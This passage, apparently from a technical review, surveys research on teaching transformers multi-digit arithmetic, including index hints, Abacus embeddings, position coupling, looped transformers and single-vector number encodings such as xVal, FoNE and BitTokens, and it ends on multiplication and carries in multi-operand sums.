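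The proof implies that the idealized learner would need ever more complex transformers as the numbers grew, such as ones with more layers or higher precision. It does not imply that a model trained on 40 digits must fail at 100. The success of index hints is also consistent with the proof, which concerns numbers of unlimited length written with a fixed set of tokens. A list of 102 labels can mark numbers of only about 100 digits, so adding numbers of any length this way would require an unlimited supply of labels.

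The guarantee also does not specify how much training is enough. In *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note that no method can calculate the required length for every C-RASP task. For two restricted versions of C-RASP, they prove that the number of examples needed grows at most exponentially with the size of the program, whereas the previous bound was doubly exponential.

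The main example is checking whether a text contains an even number of a's. C-RASP can't do this in general, but it can if the text has at most k a's. Yet transformers fail to generalize on this limited task when k is 50. The new bound explains how both can be true, since the program grows with k and the number of examples needed may grow exponentially. The same could apply to addition with a limit on the number of digits. A program might exist for numbers of up to 100 digits but be so large that a model couldn't learn it from any realistic training set. The bound only gives a maximum, though, so it may explain failures but doesn't imply that they must occur.

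### Related tasks and pretraining

Most of these proofs and experiments concern models that learn one task from scratch. A model that has learned many things might be more likely to find the general rule. In *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds*, Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a small version of this idea by training transformers on up to 16 tasks with whole numbers, including subtraction, comparison and counting digits. The training numbers had up to five digits, written two to a token, without place-value labels. On numbers of seven to ten digits, the models scored zero on addition in every mix of tasks that included it.

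This is weak evidence against the idea, because the models had not fully learned addition even within the training range. They got 86% of those sums right when trained on eight tasks and 35% when trained on 16. The total amount of training stayed the same, so each task received less of it as tasks were added. The conjecture about RASP-L applies only to models that have mastered their training data.

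Large pretrained models provide a better test. *Born a Transformer* (Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) tested how well versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters copy and look up tokens. Models trained from scratch to copy strings with repeated tokens do not generalize to longer inputs, but these pretrained models copied such strings almost perfectly at lengths of up to 50 tokens. They did make mistakes when copying meaningless Latin-style paragraphs of about 500 tokens. Most of these mistakes began at a token that was followed by different tokens elsewhere in the paragraph, so that matching the last token was not enough to determine the next one.

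Pretraining also made the models better at finding the token to the right of a given token than the one to its left, although the theory treats the two as equally hard. Fine-tuning removed this difference on tasks for which the theory guarantees success on longer inputs, but did not remove the limits on other tasks. If addition behaves like copying, pretraining should let a model add longer numbers before it fails, but not numbers of any length. The 2021 results for the largest T5 fit this prediction. When trained on numbers of up to 50 digits, the model added 60-digit numbers with few errors, but when trained on up to 15 digits, it could not add 20-digit numbers.

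## Putting place value into the position encoding

Index hints work, but they double the number of tokens. Attention compares each token with every earlier one, so Cho and colleagues estimate that this can quadruple training time and memory. The model must also predict every hint in its answer, so it can make mistakes in the labels as well as the digits. In the 2021 experiment, for example, T5 skipped from "10e38" to "10e27". And since a hint and its digit are separate tokens, the network has to match them up.

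The position encoding can carry the same information without extra text. A model already combines each token's embedding with a vector for its position. That position can be a digit's place in its own number rather than in the whole sequence, so that digits of equal place value get the same vector. Nogueira and colleagues tried this in 2021 with their blocks of ones, but they could not apply it to an answer of unknown length. Two groups avoided this problem in 2024 by having the model write its answers starting with the units digit. A program can then number each new digit by counting from the equals sign.

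### Abacus embeddings

One of the two methods comes from McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*. They write every number with its units digit first, so that 653 + 49 = 702 becomes "356+94=207", and count the digits of each number from its start:

| Token | 3 | 5 | 6 | + | 9 | 4 | = | 2 | 0 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
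| Place in its number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Each place has its own learned vector, called an Abacus embedding, which the model adds to the digit's embedding. The 3, the 9 and the 2 are all units digits, so they share a vector.

Numbering alone would not help with longer sums, because training on 20-digit numbers would never change the vector for place 50. McLeish and colleagues therefore draw a random starting number β for each training batch, with every value from 1 to k equally likely and k usually set to 100. They then number the digits β, β + 1, β + 2 and so on. In testing, β is always 1. A 20-digit operand may use vectors 1 to 20 in one batch and 81 to 100 in another, so training eventually covers all of them. Index hints also use a random starting point, but with letters instead of numbers.

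McLeish and colleagues trained 16-layer networks from scratch on 20 million sums of up to 20 digits, with all combinations of operand lengths equally common. Each run took one day on a single graphics card. Across all longer sums with operands of up to 100 digits, a standard network with Abacus embeddings averaged 92.9% accuracy. Changes to the network's layers raised this to 99.1%, and accuracy on 100-digit sums reached about 99%. Zhou, Alon and colleagues had needed to train on 40-digit numbers to reach 100 digits, and their result came from the best of ten runs. McLeish and colleagues report averages over three runs, so their figures also show that the method is more dependable.

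"Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings" also tests whether Abacus embeddings help with alignment on a simpler task, which involves no adding or carrying. The model reads two strings of binary digits, a long one containing only zeros and a shorter one containing a single 1. It has to write a string as long as the first, with the 1 in the same place as in the second. Models with Abacus embeddings handled much longer strings than models with FIRE or no position encoding. But their accuracy was lower than on addition, mostly because they wrote one zero too many or too few.

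### Position coupling

Cho and colleagues developed the other method, which they call position coupling. They keep the operands in the usual order, pad them with zeros to the same length and reverse only the answer, which they pad to one digit more than the operands. Their example is 653 + 049 = 0702, which the model sees as "653+049=2070" between a start marker and an end marker:

| Token | start | 6 | 5 | 3 | + | 0 | 4 | 9 | = | 2 | 0 | 7 | 0 | end |
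|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position number | 0 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 0 |

The position numbers in the first operand start at 6, an arbitrary choice that is random in training and fixed in testing. All units digits get position number 8, tens get 7 and hundreds get 6. The last digit of the answer has no matching digit in the operands, so it gets 5 because it comes after the digit numbered 6. The plus and equals signs get 9 because they are next to the units digits.

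With this numbering, the model never has to count digits or find the middle of the question, because the next digit always belongs to the place numbered one lower than the current token. At the equals sign, numbered 9, the model needs the operand digits numbered 8, which are 3 and 9. They sum to 12, so it writes 2. Two steps later, the current token is the 0 numbered 7, and the model needs the digits numbered 6, which are 6 and 0. It can find the carry from the tokens numbered 7. The operand digits there, 5 and 4, sum to 9, but the answer digit is 0, so a carry must have come in and another must go out. With that carry, 6 and 0 sum to 7, so the model writes 7.

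The main experiments used networks with a single layer and four attention heads:

| Longest numbers in training | Longest numbers added with over 95% accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10 digits | 70 digits |
| 20 digits | 135 digits |
| 30 digits | 200 digits |
| 40 digits | 200 digits |

The tests stopped at 200 digits, so the last two rows may understate what the models could do. The accuracies are medians over eight runs. If errors are independent, a model that gets 95% of 200-digit sums right makes about one mistake in 3,900 digits.

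However, long numbers did play a small part in choosing these models, because for each run the researchers kept the version of the network with the lowest loss on a separate set of 200-digit sums. Earlier work had found that accuracy on long numbers rises and falls during training, so a version chosen only by performance on short sums might have done worse.

Cho and colleagues also tested whether sharing position numbers was necessary. One alternative numbered the tokens consecutively from a random starting point, which trains every position vector but gives matching digits different numbers. Another used no position encoding. Models trained with either alternative could not add numbers much longer than those in training, so the benefit came from the shared numbers and not just from training all the vectors. Index hints did better than both alternatives but did not work beyond 50 digits.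 The comparison with index hints is less certain because Cho and colleagues had to write their own version, which lacked the FIRE encoding that Zhou, Alon and colleagues had used to reach 100 digits.

A follow-up paper, *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count*, treats Abacus embeddings and position coupling as the same method under two names. The main differences are in how the researchers wrote the sums and which networks they used:

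| | Abacus embeddings | Position coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers written units first | All | Only the answer |
| Padding with zeros | No | Yes |
| Plus and equals signs | Numbered 0 | Numbered next to the units digits |
| Layers in the main models | 16 | 1 to 6 |

Padding makes the task a little easier for the coupled models because it fixes the length of the answer in advance, whereas the Abacus models have to predict where the answer ends.

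### What a single layer can do

Cho and colleagues also proved that one layer with two attention heads is enough to add very long numbers if the tokens have coupled positions. For an embedding with d entries, such a network can add any two numbers of up to n digits, where

$$n = 2^{\lfloor (d-17)/2 \rfloor} - 2, \qquad d \ge 21$$

The limit is 126 digits with 32 entries, more than 8 million with 64, and about 10^74 with the 512 entries of the original transformer. It can grow this fast because a short vector can distinguish many positions. For example, ten entries that are each +1 or −1 have 1,024 combinations.

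The proof gives explicit weights for such a network. The network has one head for column sums and one for carries, and they attend to almost the same digits as the heads of the small model that the researchers trained on sums of up to five digits. This suggests that training can find a similar procedure, although the theorem shows only that suitable weights exist. The theorem also leaves out the normalization layers of real transformers.

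The theorem is consistent with Huang and colleagues' proof that addition of arbitrary length is not among the tasks with a guarantee. The theorem sets a maximum length for each embedding size and assumes that someone outside the model has already given matching digits the same position number.

A single layer without position information cannot learn addition because it ignores the order of the question's tokens. Index hints do not solve this, because a hint is linked to its digit only by being next to it, which such a layer cannot detect. In practice, index hints also needed deeper networks, and one-layer models trained with them got almost none of their training sums right.

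### More layers, or the same layers again

Cho and colleagues trained networks on sums of up to 30 digits and tested them on longer numbers. Networks with one to five layers did about equally well, while those with six did slightly worse. Extra layers should do no harm, because one layer is enough and the others could pass their input along unchanged. The researchers suggest that a deeper network has more ways to fit short sums and that training may settle on a shortcut that fails on long ones.

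Their comparison of written forms fits this idea. Without padding or reversal, the rule is more complicated, and six-layer networks did better than one-layer networks. Padding and reversal make the rule simple enough for one layer, and the six-layer networks did slightly worse with them than without them.

Still, the shortcut is a hypothesis. The best six-layer runs were nearly perfect at 200 digits, so a network with the added depth can learn a method that works, though training seems to find one less reliably. Depth also can't be harmful in general, since the Abacus models had 16 layers.

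McLeish and colleagues obtained their improvement from 92.9% to 99.1% by changing how the layers fit together. The first change, called input injection, adds a copy of the embedded question to the input of every layer, so that later layers still have direct access to the original digits. By their estimate, this can halve the errors on longer sums. The second change is to use a looped transformer, which applies the same block of layers several times. They compared designs that each passed the data through 16 layers in total:

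| Layers in the block | Times the block runs | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 122 million |
| 8 | 2 | 64 million |
| 4 | 4 | 34 million |
| 2 | 8 | 19 million |
| 1 | 16 | 12 million |

The eight-layer block, run twice, was the most accurate. On longer sums, it made half as many errors as 16 separate layers with input injection. It also beat networks with only eight layers in total, so the second pass helped. Reusing layers may help because each layer has to learn an operation that is useful in both passes, which makes it less able to learn special cases. But the looped network also has fewer parameters than one with 16 separate layers, and the comparison does not separate these effects.

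Looping helped even without Abacus embeddings. Among models trained on numbers of up to 40 digits with FIRE or with no position encoding, a single layer run 16 times did better at adding longer numbers than standard networks with about ten times as many parameters.

This design uses the same number of passes for every sum. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (Fan, Du and colleagues, 2024) instead uses more passes for longer numbers. Its model was tested on binary addition, which can be done by repeatedly adding each pair of digits without carrying and then moving the carries one place along. The model has no position encoding. It runs its block once for each digit, then produces the whole answer at once, in the usual order. After training on numbers of fewer than 20 binary digits, it was almost perfect on numbers ten digits longer than any in training. A model that always ran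 its block 20 times and wrote one token at a time did less well.

Fan and colleagues describe Abacus embeddings and position coupling as "tailor-made" for particular arithmetic problems. Their own method also needs information about each problem, because the training data must include the number of passes it requires. At test time, the method can instead stop at the pass where the model is most confident. On addition, it has reached about 30 binary digits, compared with 100 or 200 decimal digits for the other two.

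### Where the numbering runs out

Both methods fix the largest position number before training starts. In the experiment that took Abacus embeddings to 120 digits, McLeish and colleagues trained five looped models on numbers of up to 20 digits, with starting points from 1 to 101. The longest training answers had 21 digits, so the highest position used in training was 121. This was just enough for adding two 120-digit numbers, whose sum can have 121 digits. The models were at least 95% accurate up to that length, but a 122-digit answer would have required a vector that training had never changed.

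A larger k raises the limit, and the longest successful sums in these experiments were 6.8 times as long as the training numbers. But the vectors for the highest places get little training. In the 120-digit experiment, the model used the last vector only when the count started at 101 and the answer had 21 digits. With larger values of k, the models had trouble with the highest places. McLeish and colleagues expect longer training to fix this.

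The lengths that position coupling can handle do not grow indefinitely in proportion to the training length either. Models trained on numbers of up to 30 digits could add 200-digit numbers. Models trained on up to 80 digits could not add 500-digit numbers, but those trained on up to 160 could. Cho and colleagues also applied their position numbers to RoPE, which calculates its rotations from a formula and so has no untrained vectors. Ordinary RoPE failed as soon as numbers exceeded the 40 digits used in training. With coupled positions, a 12-layer model did much better on numbers of up to 100 digits, but still fell well short of the results with learned vectors.

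Writing numbers with the units digit first is harmless when a model only does arithmetic, but awkward when it also reads prose, where the year 2024 would become 4202. Coupled models need only the answer reversed. But without any reversal, one-layer models made some errors even on sums of the same lengths as those in training.

### Who supplies the structure

An experiment on sorting illustrates how much depends on the designer's choice of numbering. McLeish and colleagues trained models to sort up to ten numbers of up to ten digits each, then made either the numbers or the list longer:

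| Test | FIRE | Abacus | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers of up to 30 digits | 55.3% | 68.6% | 67.3% |
| Lists of up to 30 numbers | 21.4% | 9.7% | 21.1% |

Abacus embeddings helped with longer numbers but hurt with longer lists, which makes sense because they identify a digit's place within a number but not which number it belongs to. *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* (2025) describes a version that gives each digit one vector for its place in the number and another for the number's place in the sequence. This suits a model whose input is only a series of numbers.

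Position coupling requires even more knowledge of the task, because the designer decides which tokens correspond. This lets the designer adapt the method to other tasks with a clear structure. When each digit and its copy shared a position number, a one-layer model trained to copy strings of up to 40 digits copied 300-digit strings almost perfectly. In another task, the model had to write the number of neighbouring mines in each empty square of a grid. Separate position numbers for rows and columns let a model trained on grids up to 9 squares wide solve more than 98% of 12-by-12 grids. But Cho and colleagues say they do not know how to choose the numbers when the structure is hidden, as it is in most language.

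A model may need information beyond its training examples to handle numbers longer than those it was trained on. *Explicitly Encoding Structural Symmetry is Key to Length Generalization in Arithmetic Tasks* reports that a model with ordinary absolute positions, trained on up to five digits, became drastically less accurate at six. It cites earlier work showing that success on longer inputs is impossible in general unless the model has extra information, such as the symmetries of the task. Many rules fit a training set of short sums equally well, including rules that work only for short sums.

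Two proposals let the model do more of the position numbering. *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (2024) uses an encoding based on each token's distance from certain landmark tokens, such as the plus sign, which the model learns to choose. This worked on numbers longer than those in training, but the task was only to find the last digit of a sum. In *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025), the model predicts the position number of its next token along with the token itself. This matters in tasks where the correct position numbers depend on the contents of the question and no fixed counting rule can provide them. A designer still has to supply the correct position numbers in the training examples.

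### Attempts in general language models

Abacus embeddings apply only to digits, so a general model would need another encoding for everything else. McLeish and colleagues showed that models combining them with FIRE or RoPE can add longer numbers than models using the same encoding alone. They did not train these models on any ordinary text. To use the method in a language model, they suggest giving each digit its own token, reversing every number in the input and output, and using a program to find the numbers and count their digits. The first step rules out models with three-digit tokens.

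In August 2026, *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) still listed combining Abacus-style encodings with large-scale pretraining as an open problem. Attempts to change trained models have had mixed results. In *Number Cookbook*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on a range of number tasks. Ordinary fine-tuning helped a good deal, but the model never did better when they also changed the position encoding, the tokenizer or the way numbers were written, apparently because the changes disrupted what it had already learned.

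Barman and colleagues had more success when they supplied digit positions through the position encoding of Qwen3-0.6B, but the gain was on lengths that the model had seen in training. Yang and colleagues tried encodings other than Abacus embeddings. Neither study therefore settles whether Abacus embeddings would work in a pretrained model.

One reason to improve on plain RoPE is that it can fail on numbers longer than those in training. Yang and colleagues trained small models from scratch on sums of up to eight digits. With RoPE, the models had nearly perfect accuracy at eight digits and zero accuracy at nine, where their answers tended to be about a digit too short. RoPE also helped models learn faster from little data, which suggests that it makes length an easy shortcut. Models with no position encoding learned more slowly but did better on longer numbers.

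A more general approach is to let the position vectors change with the text. In *Rethinking Addressing in Language Models via Contextualized Equivariant Positional Encoding*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) designed TAPE, an encoding that updates each token's position vectors at every layer, using the contents of the other tokens. TAPE can start out identical to RoPE, so adding it to a pretrained model does not disrupt the model at first. When they used TAPE to double the length of text Llama 2 7B could handle, the model predicted long texts better than with three other extension methods.

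On addition, though, TAPE is far behind the specialized encodings. Zhu and colleagues trained small models from scratch on numbers of up to 40 digits and tested them on every pair of lengths up to 80 digits. TAPE averaged 32.8%, compared with 27.0% for FIRE and 26.3% for RoPE. A quarter of those pairs are within the training range, so a model that solved all of those sums and no others would score 25%. If TAPE solved all the shorter sums, it solved only about a tenth of the longer ones. The Abacus models were trained on numbers of up to 20 digits and got more than nine-tenths of their longer sums right, but a program supplied the place of every digit.

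## Representing a whole number as one vector

Abacus embeddings and position coupling mark where each digit belongs, but the model still receives a number as a string of digits and has to use attention to bring the matching ones together. Another group of methods gives the model the number's value directly. A program replaces each number in the text with a placeholder token and computes that token's vector from the number's value. 832 and 832,000 then take up one token each. To add 368 and 457, the model has to look up two tokens instead of six, one for each digit.

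The model also needs a new way to output numbers, because its vocabulary can't include a token for every possible answer. When it predicts the placeholder, an extra output layer called a number head turns the model's final vector into a value. The model therefore produces every digit of the answer in a single pass.

### One vector scaled by the value

The simplest of these methods, *xVal* (Golkar, Pettee and colleagues, 2023), multiplies the placeholder's learned vector by the number itself. The number 832 becomes 832 times that vector, and 833 becomes a vector in the same direction that is 0.12% longer. The number head outputs a single value, and training reduces the squared difference between that value and the correct one.

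A small change in an input number therefore makes only a small change in the output. Golkar and colleagues wanted this property for scientific data, where most quantities vary smoothly. When they trained models from scratch to forecast temperatures, the xVal model had a lower error than four models that each wrote numbers as text in a different way. It trained in 9 hours, compared with 19 for the most accurate of the four. On simulated planetary orbits, it was also much better at estimating an orbit's size when the true value fell in a gap in the training data.

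An error of 0.1% can be acceptable in a forecast, but it makes a sum wrong. Transformers repeatedly rescale their vectors to a standard size, which removes most of the difference between two very long vectors. xVal therefore has to scale all its inputs into the range from −5 to 5, as Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) explain in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*. If the largest number is a million, neighbouring whole numbers end up 0.000005 apart, and the number head's output has to be within half that distance of the correct value. Golkar and colleagues also tried a version with several vectors, each sensitive to a different order of magnitude. It covers a wider range, but its number head still outputs one approximate value.

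### A pair of coordinates for each digit

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *FoNE*, keep the single token but give each digit two entries in its vector. The name stands for Fourier Number Embedding. They took the idea from *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024), which describes similar wave patterns in the number vectors that language models learn unaided. For a whole number x, the k-th pair of entries is a point on a circle:

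$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi x}{10^k},\ \sin\frac{2\pi x}{10^k}\right)$$

As x increases, the first point goes once around its circle every 10 numbers, the second every 100 and the third every 1,000. For 832, the three points are:

| k | Remainder when 832 is divided by 10^k | Angle | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 72° | 0.309 | 0.951 |
| 2 | 32 | 115.2° | −0.426 | 0.905 |
| 3 | 832 | 299.52° | 0.493 | −0.870 |

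The angles give the remainders 2, 32 and 832, which are enough to work out the digits. The first remainder is the units digit, 2. Subtracting 2 from 32 leaves 30, so the tens digit is 3, and subtracting 32 from 832 leaves 800, so the hundreds digit is 8. In principle the third pair alone identifies the number, but 832 and 833 are only 0.36° apart on its circle, compared with 36° on the first. Circles with periods of 1, 0.1 and so on cover digits after the decimal point.

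Every point is the same distance from the centre of its circle, so rescaling the vector does not erase the number. In a simpler code with one entry per digit, such as [8, 3, 2] for 832, rescaling makes 888 and 999 almost identical. When Zhou, Fu and colleagues tested the simpler code on six-digit decimals, it reached 99.3% accuracy after 100 passes through the training data. FoNE did better after six passes.

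To write a number, the model produces one pair of entries for each digit of the answer. The number head compares each pair with ten evenly spaced points on a circle, one for each digit from 0 to 9, and picks the closest match. For an answer of 832, the pairs for the ones, tens and hundreds should be near 72°, 108° and 288°. The tens and hundreds angles differ from those in the input vector, so the model can't write a number by copying its input vector. In the input vector for 838, for example, the tens angle is 136.8°, which is closer to the point for 4 than to the point for 3.

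This code suits addition because adding two numbers adds their angles. On the third circle, 368 is at 132.48° and 457 is at 164.52°. The total, 297°, is the angle for 825. Kreitner and colleagues point out that adding angles needs no carrying.

However, the model still has to handle carries when it writes the digits of the answer. The sum 444 + 555 = 999 is at 359.64° on the third circle and has 9 as its hundreds digit, while 445 + 555 = 1000 is at 0° and has 0 there. To tell them apart, the model has to detect a difference of 0.36° or check the second circle and then the first, much as it would follow a carry chain through the columns. For the equivalent six-digit sums, the difference on the sixth circle is 0.00036°.

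Zhou, Fu and colleagues trained models from scratch, using the design of Llama 3.2, to compare FoNE with three other encodings. They tested addition of six-digit decimals, subtraction of five-digit whole numbers and multiplication, apparently of four-digit numbers, since the longest number in that test has eight digits. They rounded xVal's answers before scoring them by exact match:

| Encoding | Tokens for the longest number | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication |
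|---|---|---|---|---|
| FoNE | 1 | 100% | 100% | 98.6% |
| One token per digit | 5 to 8 | 99.9% | 99.7% | 81.2% |
| Llama 3.2's own tokens | 2 or 3 | 97.9% | 91.7% | 8.1% |
| xVal | 1 | 0.4% | 3.4% | 0% |

With this much training, FoNE's lead over single digits in addition is tiny. Its larger advantage is that it needs less data and time to train. A 38-million-parameter model with FoNE reached 99% on the decimal sums after training on 6,400 examples, while the models with ordinary tokens needed 409,600. Each pass through the addition data took 3 minutes 18 seconds with FoNE and 11 minutes 48 seconds with single digits. But the comparison did not include reversed answers or place-value markers, which also reduce the number of examples a model needs.

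### The bits of a floating-point number

Kreitner and colleagues base their own encoding, BitTokens, on the 64-bit floating-point format that computers use for most calculations with decimals. The format writes a number as a sign, a power of two and a binary fraction. In this form 832 is 1.625 × 2⁹, and 1.625 is 1.101 in binary:

| Part | Number of bits | Bits for 832 |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | 1 | 0 |
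| Exponent, with 1,023 added | 11 | 10000001000 |
| Digits after the binary point | 52 | 101, then 49 zeros |

Each bit becomes one entry of the vector, either 1 or −1. Kreitner and colleagues also append the bits of the number's reciprocal, which makes division easier to learn. To write a number, the number head estimates a probability for each bit and sets the bit to 1 if the probability is above one half. The format covers sizes from about 10⁻³⁰⁸ to 10³⁰⁸ with 15 to 17 significant decimal digits.

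Training penalizes errors in each bit separately, so the penalty does not always match the size of the numerical error. If the right answer is 7 (0111 in binary), an answer of 8 (1000) has four wrong bits, but an answer of 3 (0011) has only one. Kreitner and colleagues found that models could learn despite this mismatch, and that giving all the bits equal weight helped them learn the least significant ones.

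The model still has to line up digits. The format always starts with the leading 1, so bits in the same entry of two vectors can have different place values. To add 5, which is 1.01 × 2² in binary, to 832, the model has to shift the digits of 5 by seven places. The shift is the difference between the exponents, which is available from the two vectors without counting tokens. FoNE doesn't need this step because each pair has a fixed place value.

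Kreitner and colleagues expected bits to do better at multiplication. Multiplying two floating-point numbers means adding the exponents and multiplying the fractions, and a network can read each bit directly. There is no equally simple rule for points on circles. They argue that a network using FoNE has to recover the digits of both numbers, multiply them, carry, and convert the result back into angles. Their proof that each angle of the product requires information about the whole of both numbers doesn't hold for every whole-number case. For instance, the last digit of 832 × 457 depends only on 2 and 7. Taking logarithms first would turn multiplication into addition of angles but make addition hard. Their attempts to combine the two versions failed.

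The tests used small GPT-2-style models trained from scratch on 30 million examples of each task, along with ordinary web text. The numbers had up to 15 significant digits and ranged in size from 10⁻¹⁴ to 10¹⁵. For each encoding, a single model had to learn comparison, sorting, addition, multiplication and division together. The BitTokens model was nearly perfect on all five tasks. The FoNE model learned addition but struggled with multiplication and division, and the xVal model did poorly on all five, even with its inputs rescaled logarithmically to cover the range.

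FoNE multiplied poorly here despite scoring 98.6% in the earlier test, where models had to learn only one task at a time, on much shorter numbers. A network can apparently learn to convert between angles and digits for products of up to eight digits, but it may not be able to do so at 15-digit precision while learning several other tasks.

### What fits in one vector

Both encodings set a limit in advance on how long a number they can represent exactly. In FoNE, a vector with d entries can hold at most d/2 digits, as Zhou, Fu and colleagues note on their project page. The original transformer's 512 entries would therefore allow 256 digits. But the program that computes the angles uses 64-bit arithmetic, which is reliable only up to 15 digits. For longer numbers, Zhou, Fu and colleagues split the digits into groups of five, encode each group separately and join the results into one vector.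 An eight-layer model trained this way on 60-digit addition averaged 97.4% accuracy across operand lengths, producing each answer in a single pass.

BitTokens can represent the approximate size of a 60-digit number but not all its digits. The 64-bit format has an exact code for every whole number up to 2⁵³, or 9,007,199,254,740,992. The next whole number gets the same code as 2⁵³, so a model cannot learn to tell the two apart. *Neural Isomorphic Fields* (2026) likewise objects that floating-point encodings in general lose the low-order digits of long numbers. This loss hardly matters for measurements in physics, but it would make most of the 60-digit sums in the 2021 experiment impossible to answer exactly.

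Having room in the vector for more digits also doesn't guarantee success on numbers longer than those in training. Suppose a model with FoNE has nine pairs but trains only on numbers below a million. On the ninth circle, those numbers stay within 0.36° of the starting point, and the number head has to write only zeros for the highest digits. A nine-digit number would put the point at an angle that never appeared in training. Position vectors that training never updated cause a similar problem.

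Zhou, Fu and colleagues did improve results on longer numbers by combining FoNE with Abacus embeddings, but that model went back to one token per digit. It represented each digit as a point on a circle and used an Abacus embedding for the digit's place. After training on sums of up to 10 digits, it was more accurate than Abacus embeddings alone on sums of up to 50 digits, across several random starting points, so the gain came from a better representation of single digits.

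Kreitner and colleagues found that models with ordinary digit tokens were better at calculating the mean of a list than all the single-token methods, which write the whole answer at once. They attribute this to the extra passes a model makes when it writes one digit at a time, which let it spread out the calculation.

### A value signal beside the digits

The digits can also stay in the text alongside the vector. In *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models*, Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu put one extra token before each number and compute the token's vector from the number's value. The markers for thousands and millions on three-digit groups also leave the digits in place.

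They tried two ways of computing the vector. The first uses a fixed number of slots, 18 for digits before the decimal point and 22 after it. The second uses a small recurrent network that reads the digits one at a time, so it needs no maximum length. Both also include the sign, the number of digits and the number of decimal places.

The value of an answer isn't known before the model writes it, so the model first produces the extra token, and another small network predicts the value's vector from the model's current state. The model then writes the digits one at a time with that prediction as part of its input. During training, a model given the true vector could read the answer from it, so the researchers also trained the model with its own predictions. This requires two passes per example, which doubles the computation needed for training.

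They trained GPT-2 models from scratch on about 22 million problems with operands of up to seven digits. The comparison included NumeroLogic, a format that writes the number of digits before each number, as in "2:42". The scores for exact match, using the recurrent version of the new method, were:

| Task | Digits only | Digit count first | Value signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 66.0% | 53.3% | 68.2% |
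| Subtraction | 77.2% | 56.3% | 78.8% |
| Multiplication | 24.5% | 54.5% | 36.7% |
| All tasks | 68.7% | 63.3% | 72.4% |

The tasks include fractions and scientific notation, so these scores are not comparable with FoNE's. The value signal improved addition by only 2.2 percentage points. It helped more with multiplication, but writing the digit count helped even more, which suggests that much of the difficulty in multiplication was judging the size of the answer. In addition, the model still has to match digits across tokens and carry between them, and knowing a number's rough size helps little with either.

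### Pretrained models

The gains described so far come from models trained from scratch, mostly small ones. FoNE beat a pretrained Llama 3.2 with about a billion parameters, but the Llama model kept its ordinary tokens and was only fine-tuned on the same sums. Zhou, Fu and colleagues leave adding FoNE to a pretrained model for future work, and Dutulescu and colleagues do the same for their value signal. Kreitner and colleagues mixed web text into their training data and found no harm to the model's language ability, but they tested BitTokens only in small models.

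Researchers have begun experimenting with pretrained models. *ANI* (2026) proposes another way of adding numerical information to Qwen3-8B and uses xVal and FoNE as baselines. It criticizes xVal for treating every number as a quantity, when many numbers in text are names. For example, xVal would replace the number in "Room 832" with a generic token scaled by 832. Zhou, Fu and colleagues expect a model's later layers to recover what such a number means, as they must when a number is a calendar year.

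One response is to keep the original tokens and add the value to them. Barman and colleagues describe a Fourier-style encoder, attached to a language model, whose number vector can either replace the text or supplement it. The encoder combines circles like FoNE's with a separate signal for overall size. The circles' longest period is 10¹² by default, so they can't distinguish two numbers that differ by exactly a trillion without that signal.

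Replacing the text with a vector also discards how someone wrote the number. For example, 7, 7.0 and 007 would get the same vector because they have the same value. Kreitner and colleagues say the problems to solve before using BitTokens in a large general-purpose model include handling different notations and writing answers to the right number of decimal places.

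## Multiplication and sums of many numbers

Aligning digits by place value is unusually well suited to adding two numbers, because each digit of the answer depends only on the two digits in the same place and a carry of 0 or 1. In a sum of many numbers, each column has more digits and the carry can be larger. Multiplication also combines digits from different places, so matching digits by place is not enough.

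### What each digit of a product depends on

The product 47 × 36 = 1692 shows the difference:

| | Thousands | Hundreds | Tens | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit products | None | 4 × 3 = 12 | 4 × 6 = 24 and 7 × 3 = 21 | 7 × 6 = 42 |
| Carry from the column to the right | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Column total | 1 | 16 | 49 | 42 |
| Digit of the answer | 1 | 6 | 9 | 2 |

In 47 × 36 = 1692, the 9 in the tens place depends on 4 × 6 and 3 × 7, each a tens digit times a units digit, plus the 4 carried from 7 × 6. The digits 4 and 3 share the tens label, but their product contributes to the hundreds.

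Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, give the general rule. If the units are place 0, the tens place 1 and so on, it amounts to:

$$t_k = r_{k-1} + \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j, \qquad c_k = t_k \bmod 10, \qquad r_k = \left\lfloor \frac{t_k}{10} \right\rfloor$$

Here a_i and b_j are digits of the two operands, t_k is the column total, c_k is the answer digit and r_k is the carry to the next column. Place labels help a model find digits whose places are equal, but column k of a product needs pairs whose places add up to k. Finding those pairs takes arithmetic on positions, which Zhou and colleagues considered the hardest part of addition. The model must also find more digits, since multiplying two four-digit numbers produces a column with four products of digits, and the carry can reach 35.

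Large carries also make reversed order less useful. When adding two numbers, a model can work out the last carry from the answer digit it has just written, but in a long product, carries of 4 and 14 give the same digit.

### Looking one column ahead

Adding many numbers still means adding digits with the same place value, but the carry can be larger. It is at most 1 for two numbers, 3 for four and 9 for ten. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) propose that when language models write a sum starting with the leading digit, they estimate the carry from only the next column to the right.

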